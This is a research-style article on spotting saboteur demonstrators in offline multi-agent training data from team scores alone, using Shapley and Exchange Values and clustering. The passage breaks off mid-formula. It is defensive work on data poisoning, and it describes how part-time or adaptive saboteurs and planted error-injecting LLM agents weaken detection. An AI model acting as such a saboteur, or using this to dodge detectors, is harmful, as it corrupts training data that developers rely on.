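# Detecting saboteur demonstrators in offline multi-agent data using only outcomes

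## What is a saboteur demonstrator, and what does the detector see?

Many AI systems learn by imitation. Engineers collect recordings of people or programs doing a task and train a model to act as they did. A demonstrator is a person or program whose recorded behaviour goes into the training set. An annotator supplies labels or preferences instead, and "contributor" covers both. Large collections draw on many contributors whom nobody has vetted, and some of them do the task badly. A saboteur is a contributor who lowers the result on purpose. The detection problem is to find saboteurs mostly or entirely from outcomes, with little or no evidence of what each contributor did.

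A cooking game makes a convenient small case. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, simplified the video game Overcooked to study how AI programs cooperate with people. Two players share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and serve it. Each soup earns every player 20 points, whoever did the work. Suppose that a log of such games reads as follows (the names and numbers are invented):

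| Game | Players | Soups served |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana, Ben | 8 |
| 2 | Ana, Dee | 5 |
| 3 | Ben, Dee | 1 |
| 4 | Cal, Dee | 1 |

Dee is a saboteur who spends each game standing where the other player needs to go. The only sign of this in the log is the soup count. The soup count is an outcome score, a single number for the result of a whole episode, given to the group rather than to each member. Such scores are common because judging individuals takes a lot of work. *Select to Perfect* (Franzmeyer, Elkind and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of a football result, the number of incidents in a recording of traffic, and whether an online discussion went awry.

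The log is also offline data, a fixed record collected earlier, so the analyst cannot seat Dee with a new partner or ask Cal for another game. Real collections are often small too. Carroll and colleagues ended up with 12 to 17 games between human players for each kitchen layout, and researchers were still using them to clone human play seven years later, in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026).

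### Why copying everyone copies the saboteur

Behaviour cloning means training a model to copy the actions recorded in demonstrations. In the cooking game, Carroll and colleagues cut each two-player recording into two single-player ones. Every moment then becomes a training example. It pairs a description of the kitchen as that player found it (where the partner stands, where the nearest onion is, which pots are full) with the action the player took, out of six possible ones. A small neural network assigns a probability to each of the six, and training raises the probability of the action the player chose. Formally, it minimises

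−Σ log π(a | s),

where s is the situation, a the recorded action, and π(a | s) the probability that the model gives to that action in that situation.

This sum does not include the soup count, so Dee's choice to stand still in front of the counter carries the same weight as Ana's choice to fetch an onion. Where good and hostile players met the same situation, the model learns a mixture of their actions. Some situations arise only when a player is already obstructing a partner, and the saboteur's next action may be the only example for those situations.

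Franzmeyer and colleagues measured the damage in simulation. They built a log from 100 programs, of which 75 played close to optimally and 25 played to hinder their partners. The hostile programs used the same planning algorithm with its costs inverted, and the researchers made the cell next to the counter attractive to them so that they would stand there and block their partners. In a layout named Cramped Room, a model cloned from all 100 programs scored 40.8, while a model cloned only from programs with a high estimated effect on the team (their Exchange Value) scored 104.2. The paper describes the score as a number of soups, but values of this size fit the game's points. At 20 points a soup, the two models would have delivered about two and five soups.

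### Why high-scoring games are a poor filter

Throwing away the bad games and copying the rest can only accept or reject a pair of players together, because the score belongs to the pair. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) notes that developers of AI agents routinely discard failed attempts in this way. With a threshold of five soups, the rule keeps games 1 and 2 of the invented log. Dee's play in game 2 enters the training set because Ana was good enough to work around it. Cal's play is left out entirely because Cal's only game was with Dee.

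If 25 of 100 players are saboteurs and everyone plays everyone else once, 38% of the games pair a saboteur with a good player. Discarding all of these games removes a quarter of the good players' recordings, but each game kept includes a saboteur's recording.

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested a filter that kept only games scoring above the median. In the Cramped Room layout, a model cloned from those games scored 64.8, better than one cloned from all players but far below one cloned from selected players. In a second layout, Coordination Ring, the filter did about as well as selecting players, scoring 14.6 against 12.4, a gap within the spread between runs. The average game in that log scored only 3 points, so the log probably contained little good play for either method to find.

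Even a sensible score threshold can miss a weak player whose partner is strong. When Carroll and colleagues cleaned their human recordings, they dropped games that scored below roughly what one person could achieve alone, which was 220 points in Cramped Room. A competent player whose partner did nothing could still reach that score, and both players' recordings would be kept. Low scores can also occur when no one is sabotaging the game. In the same work, programs that always took their most favoured action often fell into loops that lasted for the rest of the game, and scored little or nothing.

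The same problem arises with a single agent. *FailPatch* (2026), a work on robot control, screened 200 successful simulated runs and excluded 22 from its pool of reliable examples because of serious flaws along the way, such as a visible collision or a wrong object picked up and later exchanged. Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* that a successful recording of an AI agent at a computer terminal may rest on a leaked answer, while a failed one may contain useful diagnosis and recovery. They had a model review each recording without being told whether it had succeeded, and kept 2,852 of about 3,070. None of this was sabotage, but it weakens the filter's assumption that a good result implies good conduct.

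Methods designed for teams can have the same weakness. *MisoDICE* (Bui and Mai, 2025) learns from team recordings of mixed and unlabelled quality by first picking out the expert ones. It classifies whole recordings, so it would treat a saboteur as an expert if the team's recording were classified as expert.

### Six kinds of contributor

Bad data comes from contributors with quite different aims, and the aim shapes the trace they leave.

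| Contributor | Aim | Possible conduct in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Unskilled | To do the task well | Takes long routes, fetches the wrong item |
| Careless | To finish with little effort | Wanders, waits, repeats one action |
| Consistently reversed | The worst possible result | Blocks the counter in every game |
| Part-time saboteur | To do harm without losing access | Cooks well in most games, blocks in a few |
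| Colluding group | A result the members have agreed on | Members cook well together and badly with everyone else |
| Credit-seeker | A high score or more pay | Looks for strong partners and lets them cook |

The reversed contributor, the part-time saboteur and the colluders are saboteurs in the strict sense. The others may lower the result, but not on purpose.

Most of the evidence about these types comes from crowdsourcing, in which websites pay many anonymous workers small sums for labels or answers. Carelessness seems to be the most common fault there. In *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, Gadiraju, Kawase and colleagues (2015) surveyed 1,000 workers, of whom 432 failed at least one of two simple attention checks. Nearly 60% of those 432 were "fast deceivers", the researchers' term for workers who pasted the same text into several answers or typed gibberish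 to collect the payment. Accuracy alone is not enough to tell such people from incompetent workers. Kazai, Kamps and Milic-Frayling (2011) also used completion time and the share of usable labels to separate spammers, sloppy workers and incompetent ones.

Credit-seeking and carelessness can overlap. *Prospect Theory Based Crowdsourcing for Classification in the Presence of Spammers* (2019) describes greedy workers who answer as many questions as they can to earn more money. Their guesses make the labels somewhat less accurate. A cook who only picks strong partners may do no harm but still have a record that overstates their skill.

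A saboteur needs competence to sabotage consistently. The model in *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention* (2013) treats skill and intention as separate quantities. An adversary with enough skill to answer a question correctly picks at random among the wrong answers, while one without that skill guesses as an honest worker would. An incompetent saboteur is therefore hard to distinguish from an incompetent helper, and does less damage than a skilled saboteur.

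*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "part-time troll" for a user who gives reversed labels only some of the time, and treats this as the typical case. Its main experiments set the reversal rate at 80%, so these trolls misbehave much more often than a saboteur who behaves well on most occasions. Even crude part-time cheating can produce more accurate results than honest work. *How Much Spam Can You Take?* (Vuurens, de Vries and Eickhoff, 2011) reports a small study of workers judging whether documents were relevant to a search. Three workers who apparently cheated on most questions and answered a few properly had an average accuracy of 0.52, while two who seemed honest but imprecise averaged 0.45. Five people are too few to generalize from, but a ranking by accuracy would have placed these apparent cheats above the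 workers who seemed honest.

Colluders pose a different problem because many methods for combining labels assume that annotators make mistakes independently. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a review of the field, describes cooperation among adversaries as particularly damaging for this reason. Collusion takes little planning. In the simulation in *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023), the colluders draw one label at random and all give it, which is enough to shift a majority vote.

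A detector cannot observe a demonstrator's intentions. Gadiraju and colleagues, who devised a numerical measure of "maliciousness", warn that nobody can learn a worker's real intentions from the responses alone. When Carroll and colleagues paired people with AI partners in the cooking game, many made no effort to cook and instead watched the AI or got in its way. The researchers found this by reviewing the games by hand, and guessed that the players, knowing their partner was an AI, wanted to see where it would fail. The simulated saboteurs of Franzmeyer and colleagues also get in their partners' way, so even an analyst who had watched both sets of games would have needed other evidence to tell curiosity from malice.

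### How much the detector has to go on

Outcome-only detection means judging contributors from results and participation records, without examining what each one did. Its power depends heavily on whether each name refers to the same contributor throughout the log.

When the data contain only results, each player gets a new identifier in every game. Dee is "player 4" in one line and "player 6" in the next, so the analyst can rate games but not individual players. Franzmeyer and colleagues point out that two players who appear only once, and in the same game, must receive equal credit. The public recordings of human cooks have this form.

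If demonstrators have lasting identities, the analyst of the invented log can now see that Ben's total fell from eight soups to one when Dee took Ana's place, and that Ana's fell from eight to five when Dee took Ben's. Both drops cast suspicion on Dee. The log still gives no useful information about Cal, since Cal never played with anyone else.

A full record of behaviour also includes every action, so a detector that uses it is no longer outcome-only. Franzmeyer and colleagues used such records for the anonymous human games. They grouped players by how they acted in the 200 most common situations, then used the groups to help estimate each player's effect. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) removed under-performing cooking games using rules of thumb about whether both players were engaged.

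Blame is hard to assign even with a full record. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave AI models complete transcripts of failed jobs and asked for the earliest step that had caused the failure. The best model identified the right agent in 67% of the short transcripts and 82% of the long ones. No directly prompted model found the exact step in more than 52% of the short transcripts or 39% of the long ones. The models were looking for mistakes, and a saboteur who carefully hid the sabotage would presumably be harder to catch.

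### Three things that count as an outcome

Researchers use "outcome" to mean the team score, agreement among labels, or the performance of the trained model. Only detection based on the team score is outcome-only in the strict sense.

When several annotators label the same items and nobody knows the true labels, a detector can use their agreement in place of a result, though annotators can agree on a wrong label. The method in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) splits annotators into two groups by the correlations between their answers, but to tell which group is hostile it needs either one trusted annotator or the assumption that most are honest. Honest annotators also disagree with each other, which makes spammers harder to identify. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) found that with most of the methods it tested, removing more annotators narrowed the range of opinion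 without identifying spammers more accurately. Agreement is outcome-only in a looser sense, because the analyst sees every answer each annotator gave, and in a labelling job those answers are most of what an annotator does.

Developers ultimately care about the trained model's performance. Ju and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise unsafe messages. Its error rate was 4% when all the contributors were helpful and 31% when half of them were trolls. Developers can also use performance to judge whether removing suspect data helped. In *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026), a robot trained on unfiltered demonstrations succeeded 73.8% of the time. Removing the demonstrations that the paper's own method flagged as not matching their instructions raised this to 78.8%, while removing those flagged by a rival method lowered it to 67.5%. Performance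 is also an outcome-only measure in a looser sense, because the model has learned from the content of every contribution. Its score reflects all the contributions together, so to connect it to one contributor, the analyst has to retrain without that contributor's data or estimate the effect of doing so. The analyst also needs test data that no saboteur has touched.

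## How can one player's effect be worked out from team scores?

Isolating one player's effect on a team score requires comparing teams that included the player with teams that did not. Game theorists have studied such comparisons in coalition games since the early 1950s.

A coalition game consists of a set N of n players and a function v that assigns a number v(S) to every group S of those players. The number is the result the group achieves by working together, and it depends only on who is in the group. An empty group achieves nothing, so v(∅) = 0. In the cooking game, v(S) is the score the members of S get when they share a kitchen, averaged over many games if luck plays a part.

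### The Shapley Value

The best-known way to divide a group's result among its members is the Shapley Value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's expected marginal worth to a group formed at random. Suppose that the players enter the kitchen one at a time, in random order, and that each arrival changes the score. A player's Shapley Value is the average change on that player's arrival, over all possible orders:

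SV_i = Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / [n · C(n−1, |S|)]

The sum runs over every group S that excludes player i, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such groups of the same size as S. Each group size therefore gets the same total weight, split equally among the groups of that size.

In the invented log, Ana and Ben made eight soups together, Ana and Dee made five, and Ben and Dee made one. If we also knew that Ana alone makes six soups, Ben alone three, Dee alone none, and all three together six, we could calculate each player's Shapley Value by averaging how much the soup count changes when that player joins, over the six orders in which the three can arrive. In two orders Dee comes first and the count stays at zero. When Dee joins Ana, the count falls from six to five, and when Dee joins Ben, it falls from three to one. In the last two orders Dee comes third and the count falls from eight to six.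 Dee's Shapley Value is therefore (0 + 0 − 1 − 2 − 2 − 2)/6, or about −1.17. Ana's is about 5.33 and Ben's about 1.83.

In every coalition game, the players' Shapley Values add up to the full team's result, which is six for the three players here. A player who never changes any group's result gets zero. A negative value means that, on average, a group does worse with the player than without.

The exact calculation needs the result of every possible group. Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues (2023) point out in *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* that there are 2ⁿ groups for n players, which is more than 10³⁰ for 100 players. Their methods estimate the values from a sample of groups, but they let the analyst choose which groups to evaluate, which is impossible with offline data.

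### When every team has the same size

The solo and three-player results above were made up for the example. The log contains only pairs, as any log of a two-player game must. Each term in the Shapley formula compares a group's result with the result of the same group plus one member. A log of pairs always lacks at least one of these results, so the analyst cannot compute any term. Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate the problem with football, where matches give results for full teams but not for the smaller teams the formula requires.

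Guessing the missing results does not help. Every player's Shapley Value includes the value of the full group, v(N), with weight 1/n. If no game included all n players, the analyst would have to guess v(N) and could give Dee any Shapley Value by changing the guess.

Even a log with many team sizes may lack the ones needed to work out a player's effect. *Statistical Cost Sharing* (2017) studies how to calculate Shapley Values from a fixed sample of groups, when no others can be queried. If the sample comes from a distribution that does not suit the standard methods, imitating those methods takes exponentially many observations, even when every possible group is equally likely to appear. A group drawn this way from 100 players almost always has between 35 and 65 members, whereas the Shapley Value gives groups of two as much weight as groups of fifty.

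### The Exchange Value

Franzmeyer and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing a player instead of adding one. The Exchange Value of player i is the expected change in the team's score when i takes the place of a randomly chosen other player. The team has the same size before and after the swap, so a log with a single team size is enough. For teams of size m, the definition comes down to a difference between two averages:

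EV_i = (average score of all teams of size m that include i) − (average score of all teams of size m that do not)

If player i replaces each member in turn of every team without i, the swaps produce every team with i equally often. The average change in score is therefore the average score of teams with i minus the average score of teams without i. If there are several team sizes, the analyst makes this comparison within each size and averages the results.

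Suppose players a, b and c each add 5 to the score of any team they join, a saboteur s adds −3, and each of the six possible pairs plays once. The pairs ab, ac and bc each score 10, and the pairs as, bs and cs each score 2.

| Player | Average score with the player | Average score without | Exchange Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 22/3 | 14/3 | 2.67 |
| b | 22/3 | 14/3 | 2.67 |
| c | 22/3 | 14/3 | 2.67 |
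| s | 2 | 10 | −8 |

The saboteur's effect is −8 because s takes a seat that one of the others would have filled, so the team gets a contribution of −3 instead of 5.

When teams of every size are possible, the two values have an exact relationship:

EV_i = n/(n−1) × (SV_i − v(N)/n)

The Exchange Value can be derived from a form of the Shapley Value that Kolpaczki and colleagues use. For each group size, they take the average result of groups with the player and subtract the average result of groups without the player that are one member smaller. The Shapley Value is the average of these n differences. Regrouping the terms to pair groups of equal size leaves one term over, v(N)/n, because no group of size n leaves anybody out. The other terms form n−1 differences between groups of equal size, and the average of those differences is the Exchange Value.

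In the example, contributions add up, so each player's Shapley Value is their own contribution, and v(N) is 12. The formula gives 4/3 × (−3 − 3) = −8 for s and 4/3 × (5 − 3) = 2.67 for each of the others. These match the values calculated from pairs alone. The match is less exact when players affect one another. Dee's Exchange Value is −5 when calculated from the pairs that Ana, Ben and Dee formed, and −4.75 when the invented solo results are included.

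The Shapley Value and the Exchange Value rank players in the same order when they cover the same team sizes. Zero means something different in each, because the Shapley Value compares a player with an empty place and the Exchange Value compares a player with a substitute from the same pool.

### A score relative to the pool

The four Exchange Values in the table add up to zero, as they do in any pool. Across all players, the mean of the "with" averages and the mean of the "without" averages both equal the overall average score (here 6), so the differences cancel. If one player scores above zero, at least one other must score below it, even if every player in the pool is excellent and honest.

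For example, Ana, Ben and Dee formed three pairs. The two with Ben averaged 4.5 soups, and the one without Ben made five. Ben's Exchange Value is therefore −0.5, although Ben did nothing wrong. The value is negative because Ana is a much better cook.

A passive player can get an even lower value. If a fifth player joins the example but stands in a corner and never changes the score, the formula gives this player −v(N)/(n−1), which here is −12/4 = −3. The saboteur's value is now −6.75, and a, b and c have 3.25 each. The bystander's value is closer to the saboteur's than to the good players', even though filling an otherwise empty place with the bystander wouldn't lower the team's score. In a two-player kitchen, someone else could have had the place, so the low value is fair for choosing whom to copy but misleading as evidence of sabotage.

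The opposite error occurs in a bad pool. If s, who adds −3, is pooled with three players who each add −10, the Exchange Value of s rises to +7 and the others have −2.33 each. A developer who copied every player with a positive Exchange Value would copy only s, a saboteur.

The missing zero point mostly reflects the data rather than a defect of this particular score. In *Teams*, an econometric study of how to infer individual contributions from team output, Bonhomme (2021) notes that when one player replaces another in a five-player team, the change in output identifies the difference between their contributions but not either contribution itself. The six scores in the worked example fit contributions of 5 from each good player and −3 from the saboteur, s. They fit equally well if each good player adds 3, s adds −5 and every game starts with a bonus of 4, or if each good player adds 13, s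 adds 5 and every game starts with a penalty of 16. In the last case, s is a weak but useful cook. The Exchange Value of s is −8 in all three cases.

### Estimating the value from the games that took place

Few logs contain every possible team. A pool of 100 players can form 4,950 pairs, and a collection may hold a few hundred games. Franzmeyer and colleagues show that a sample still gives an unbiased estimate if its teams are drawn uniformly at random from the possible ones. The analyst averages the scores of the games that included the player and subtracts the average of those that did not. Each game helps to estimate every player's value, since each player was either in it or out of it. Kolpaczki and colleagues also reuse each score across all players when estimating Shapley Values.

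Unbiased estimates can still be very inaccurate. Suppose that 75 of the 100 players add 5 points and 25 are saboteurs who add −3. A saboteur whose only game was with a good partner has an average score of 2, and so does a good player whose only game was with a saboteur. With 500 games, each player appears in about ten, and random variation in partners shifts a player's average by about one point, which is small compared with the eight-point gap between good players and saboteurs. But if chance variation from other sources has a standard deviation of about 12 points per game, the error in a player's estimate grows to about 4 points, half the gap.

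More games reduce that error but do not correct the bias that arises when players choose their partners or an organiser matches them by skill. In the invented log, Cal played once, with Dee, and they made one soup. The other three games averaged 4.67, so Cal's estimated Exchange Value is −3.67. Ben also made one soup with Dee, but he played a second game with Ana and his estimate is +1.5, so the difference between Ben and Cal comes entirely from their partners.

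An assumption about how players' contributions combine can partly replace random grouping. Bonhomme treats a team's output as the sum of its members' contributions plus chance, and estimates the contributions by regression, generalising the "plus-minus" statistic of American team sports. The estimates remain sound even if good workers seek each other out, as long as nobody chooses teams by knowing in advance which will be lucky. On the invented log, the estimated contributions are 6 soups for Ana, 2 each for Ben and Cal, and −1 for Dee. Cal now looks as good as Ben because both did equally well with the same partner.

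That result depends on the assumption that contributions add up, and four games with four unknowns leave no extra data to test it. When Bonhomme applied the additive model to economists' publications and inventors' patents, it fit both imperfectly because strong collaborators gained something extra from working together. Sabotage may well follow a similar pattern, since blocking the counter presumably reduces a fast cook's soup count more than a slow cook's. The Exchange Value does not require contributions to add up. When teams are random, it averages a player's effect over all the partners the player might have had.

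Both approaches assume that a player behaves in much the same way from game to game. Franzmeyer and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. Bonhomme makes a similar assumption about workers and limits the data to five consecutive years to keep it plausible. A player who sabotages only some games violates the assumption, and the estimate then combines those games with the ones they played well.

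### Copying only players above a threshold

Franzmeyer and colleagues put the scores to use in a training method they call EV2BC, short for "Exchange Value based Behaviour Cloning". It is ordinary behaviour cloning, restricted to players whose estimated Exchange Value exceeds a threshold c. Training minimises

−Σ_i 1[EV_i > c] · Σ log π(action | situation)

where the inner sum covers everything player i did in the log, and the factor 1[EV_i > c] is one for players above the threshold and zero for the rest.

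EV2BC can copy one player in a game and ignore the other, whereas Bui and Mai's method cannot because it labels whole team recordings. In the worked example, the six games produce twelve single-player recordings. With a threshold of zero, EV2BC keeps the nine by a, b and c and drops the three by s. A filter that kept only the games scoring 10 would also exclude s, but it would leave six recordings. The three extra recordings that EV2BC keeps show good players coping with an obstructive partner, which a model may need to learn.

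The choice of threshold matters little when the scores are exact, because any value between the two kinds of player separates them. With noisy scores the two kinds overlap, and every threshold either loses good players or lets in saboteurs. Return to the pool of 75 good players and 25 saboteurs, whose true Exchange Values are about 2 and −6, and suppose that the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 4. The expected results are as follows:

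| Threshold | Good players copied (of 75) | Saboteurs copied (of 25) | Saboteurs' share of those copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 73 | 12.5 | 15% |
| −2 | 63 | 4 | 6% |
| 2 | 38 | 0.6 | 1.5% |
| 6 | 12 | 0.03 | 0.3% |

Raising the threshold from −6 to −2 seems worthwhile because it excludes eight or nine saboteurs and only ten good players. Raising it from 2 to 6 excludes about 26 more good players and, on average, less than one more saboteur. Past some point, the lost data must do more damage than the remaining sabotage, since data from twelve players covers far fewer situations than data from 63. That point depends on how much data the task needs and how much harm a few bad examples do, and the Exchange Values contain no information about either.

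Franzmeyer and colleagues set their thresholds by rank, at the 90th, 67th or 50th percentile depending on the dataset, so that the model copied the top tenth, third or half of the players. An analyst can use a threshold by rank without knowing what a particular Exchange Value means, but it discards the same share of players however many saboteurs there are. Copying the top third of the pool above would leave out at least 42 of its 75 good players. If 60 of the 100 players were saboteurs, the top half would include at least ten saboteurs, even with perfectly accurate scores.

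## How well have contribution scores found planted saboteurs?

The most direct test of a contribution score is to plant known saboteurs in a log and check whether the score ranks them last. Franzmeyer and colleagues came close to this when they tried the Exchange Value in the cooking game, a game about a shared resource, and the combat game StarCraft, but only the cooking game included players who set out to do harm. They mostly measured success by how well a model performed after copying the selected players. This is indirect evidence about detection, because a model can do badly even when the selection is perfect.

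The experiments compared EV2BC, which copies only players with high Exchange Values, with three alternatives. The first copied every player. The second copied everyone in games with a team score above a cut-off. The third, OMAR, was a reinforcement-learning method, which tries to learn which actions lead to reward. Its only reward was the team score at the end of each game. EV2BC copied the top tenth of players in the shared-resource game, the top third in StarCraft and the top half in the cooking game. The team-score cut-offs were set at the same percentiles.

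### Twenty-five saboteurs among 100 cooks

In the cooking log, all 75 good players shared one setting and all 25 saboteurs shared another, so the pool contained essentially two kinds of player. For each pairing in the log, the researchers ran ten games of 400 time steps and averaged the scores, which reduced the effect of luck to about a third of its size in a single game. An analyst with a fixed log often has only one game per pairing, or none.

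The researchers also simulated players ranging from fully hostile to near-optimal. When the log covered every possible pair, a player's Exchange Value correlated strongly with their position on this scale. This is the best direct evidence that the score can detect sabotage. The paper does not report how many of the 25 saboteurs in the first log ranked below the cut-off.

The trained models scored as follows:

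| Log | Copy everyone | Copy high-scoring games | OMAR | Copy selected players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room, 25% saboteurs | 40.8 | 64.8 | 25.6 | 104.2 |
| Coordination Ring, 25% saboteurs | 10.4 | 14.6 | 9.5 | 12.4 |
| Coordination Ring, hostile to near-optimal | 15.4 | 24.0 | 12.4 | 30.2 |
| Cramped Room, human players | 153.3 | 163.3 | 12.5 | 170.9 |
| Coordination Ring, human players | 104.9 | 102.2 | 12.4 | 114.9 |

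In Cramped Room, selecting players scored 39 points higher than filtering games, a difference far larger than the variation between training runs. In Coordination Ring with 25% saboteurs, filtering games scored slightly higher. The paper does not mention this exception when it states that its method "clearly outperforms" the alternatives.

That exception does not show that the Exchange Value failed to find the saboteurs, because even the good players in that log cooked very little. Pairs of good players make up 56% of all possible pairs, so if the log covered all pairs evenly, its average of 3 points means two good players together averaged at most about 5 points, or one soup every four games. The same calculation for Cramped Room gives at most about 30 points.

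The cut-off also made the task easier. If 25 of 100 players are saboteurs and the top half are copied, a saboteur is copied only if it outranks at least 26 good players. The success in Cramped Room therefore shows that the score can separate two very different kinds of player when the data are plentiful and the cut-off is lenient.

### Greedy and half-trained players

In the shared-resource game, players draw from a common pool that starts at 200 units and grows by 25% at each step. If they empty it, nothing grows back. Franzmeyer and colleagues simulated 12 players in groups of three. Each player followed a fixed rule, such as taking ten units every time or the average of what the others had just taken. The outcome score was either the final size of the pool, the total amount taken, or the amount taken by the player who took the least.

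The final pool held 2,694 units when the model copied everyone, 5,324 when it copied the best games and 10,577 when it copied selected players. The player who got least received 2.4, 4.6 and 44.2 units respectively, a proportionally wider gap. These are large effects, but the top tenth of 12 players is only one or two, so the experiment shows that the Exchange Value can pick out one of the better rules from a dozen. A 120-player version used ten copies of each original player, so it added no new kinds of behaviour. The greedy players harmed the group, but only as a side effect of taking too much.

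The weak players in StarCraft were unskilled rather than hostile. The researchers built a pool of 200 agents by saving copies at the start, middle and end of training. They recorded 100 random teams of three to six agents, although the pool allows about 2.5 billion teams of five alone. EV2BC scored 17.4, 20.3 and 10.0 in three scenarios, while the game filter scored 15.4, 16.6 and 9.1.

Those results relied on agents' actions as well as outcomes. Each agent had a new identifier in every game, so the researchers grouped agents by their sequences of actions before estimating Exchange Values. They also dropped low-scoring games before selecting agents, because they had found that this improved performance. The advantage over the game filter therefore reflects both team scores and behaviour, and the pool contained no saboteurs.

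### Pooling players who have few games

An Exchange Value based on two or three games depends heavily on who the player's partners were. EV-Clustering, also by Franzmeyer and colleagues, reduces this error by grouping players who seem to affect the score in similar ways and estimating one value per group. If 25 players with ten games each share a cluster, the estimate draws on up to 250 games, and the random error falls to about a fifth of what it would be with one player's ten games.

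The method works as follows:

1. Start with a random assignment of players to a fixed number of clusters.
2. Treat each cluster as a single player, and average the scores of all games whose teams came from the same combination of clusters.
3. Calculate each cluster's Exchange Value from these averages and give it to every member.
4. Adjust the assignment so that the values vary as much as possible across all players.

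The researchers repeated this search from 500 starting points and kept the assignment with the greatest variance among its clusters' values. They chose this criterion because a poor assignment mixes good and bad players in every cluster, which makes those values nearly equal.

In the earlier example, good players a, b and c each had an Exchange Value of 2.67, and saboteur s had −8. Suppose, for simplicity, that each player receives the average value of their cluster. If s has its own cluster, the values don't change and their variance is 21.3. If c and s share a cluster, both receive −2.67 while a and b keep 2.67, and the variance falls to 7.1. The search maximises variance, so it favours the clustering that isolates the saboteur. When players' contributions are additive, maximising the variance is equivalent to grouping players by their true contributions.

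To test the method, the researchers measured how much the players' hidden characters, which the method never used, varied within each cluster. With half the data observed, clustering reduced this variance by about 89%. Random clusters had a variance of 5.11, so an 89% reduction from that level leaves about 0.56, compared with 0.16 for perfect clusters.

Half of all pairs in a pool of 100 players is 2,475 pairings, or about 50 partners for each player, whereas Carroll and colleagues had at most 17 human games per kitchen. The clusters became more mixed as the share of observed data fell. One likely reason is that the search cannot separate variance caused by skill from variance caused by luck, so with few games it groups players by their luck with partners.

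Clustering by scores alone cannot work when each player appears in only one game, as in the human cooking data. For those games, Franzmeyer and colleagues first compressed the frequencies of each player's recorded actions into three numbers and sorted the players into three groups. EV-Clustering then started from these groups, with a small penalty for moving players out of them.

The human results in the table therefore depend on records of behaviour, not outcomes alone. They are also less decisive than the simulated result in Cramped Room. With five training runs per method, the lead of 7.6 points over the game filter in Cramped Room is less than two standard errors, while the lead of 12.7 points in Coordination Ring is more than three. Nobody knows which human players were obstructive, so the better scores cannot show whether the method found them.

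### Saboteurs who never change

Every simulated saboteur in the cooking game was hostile in every game. This makes them easier to detect with the Exchange Value, because each extra game adds evidence of the same behaviour. A saboteur that is hostile in only some games is much harder to find.

In the invented pool from the previous section, 75 good players add 5 points and 25 saboteurs add −3, so the two groups' Exchange Values are about 8 points apart. If the saboteurs cook well in four games out of five, they add 3.4 points on average, and the gap shrinks to 1.6. Random error falls only with the square root of the number of games, so an analyst would need 25 times as many games to separate the groups with the same confidence.

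An adaptive saboteur could also choose when to do harm, for example by sabotaging only the games that matter most or by stopping when its score gets low. The Exchange Value averages over all of a player's games and ignores their order, so it would not show a sudden change in behavior. The simulated saboteurs did not know their scores and could not respond to them. Their results measure how well the method finds constant, severe sabotage, and are at best an upper limit on how well it would find anything subtler.

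### Later methods for team recordings

More recent work on learning from mixed team data has generally added information about behaviour instead of extracting more from team scores. In MisoDICE, Bui, Mai and Nguyen ask a language model to compare pairs of StarCraft recordings, using the units' health, positions and actions. They train a second model on these comparisons to assign a reward to each action, then label the recordings with the highest total reward as expert. The method needs no team score, and each label applies to the whole team.

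In *Offline Multi-Agent Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Agent-aware Direct Preference Optimization*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to find good agents in bad teams. They mixed stronger and weaker agents in StarCraft teams and trained a model on 500 pairs of recordings. For each pair, the model learned which team had done better and which version of each agent was better. The labels for individual agents came from a script with access to how well each agent had been trained. The resulting method outscored plain behaviour cloning on all 24 datasets.

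The training data include judgments of individuals, so this is not outcome-only detection. Even with these labels, two of the four model designs that Kou and colleagues tried gave many weak agents more than an average share of the credit. If the task is hard with both individual labels and full recordings, team scores alone are unlikely to be enough in games this complex.

*Cooperative Multi-Agent Vision-Language-Action Models via Reinforced Fine Tuning* (Xu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) divides credit at a finer scale, among the individual actions of robots working together. A critic model predicts the team's final result from the current situation, then updates its prediction as it receives each robot's action in turn. The change in the prediction is the credit for that action. The robots then train only on actions with positive credit. In one failed attempt to lift a pot, the arm that missed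 its handle received less credit.

On eight simulated tasks, this stage raised the average success rate by 8.1 percentage points. Extra human demonstrations account for part of the gain. On four of the harder tasks, success rose from 42.8% to 50.3% without them and to 56.0% with them. The critic learns from a shared team reward, but it also requires data on the situation and every robot's actions, so the method is not outcome-only. Because the method scores actions rather than robots, it might reject a part-time saboteur's harmful actions and keep the rest. This remains untested because the experiments included no saboteurs.

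### Scoring language-model agents in a team

Researchers can also test contribution scores on teams of language-model agents, using success on a shared task as the outcome score. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes dividing this score among the agents by Shapley value, with a negative share marking an agent that lowers the result. The method needs only outcomes, but it needs them for every subset of the team. A developer can obtain these by rerunning the task with some agents removed, but reruns are impossible with offline data.

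*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead derives credit from the content of the agents' work. One of its experiments compares this credit with Shapley values in a medical task where three agents solve separate parts of a problem. The agents cannot affect one another's work, so the experiment does not test sabotage that obstructs a teammate.

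Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, did plant hostile agents. Their main experiments used teams of five, in which three agents had instructions to introduce subtle errors. Each agent has a credibility score that determines how much weight its answers receive. After each question, the system updates the score:

new credibility = old credibility × (1 + η × contribution × reward)

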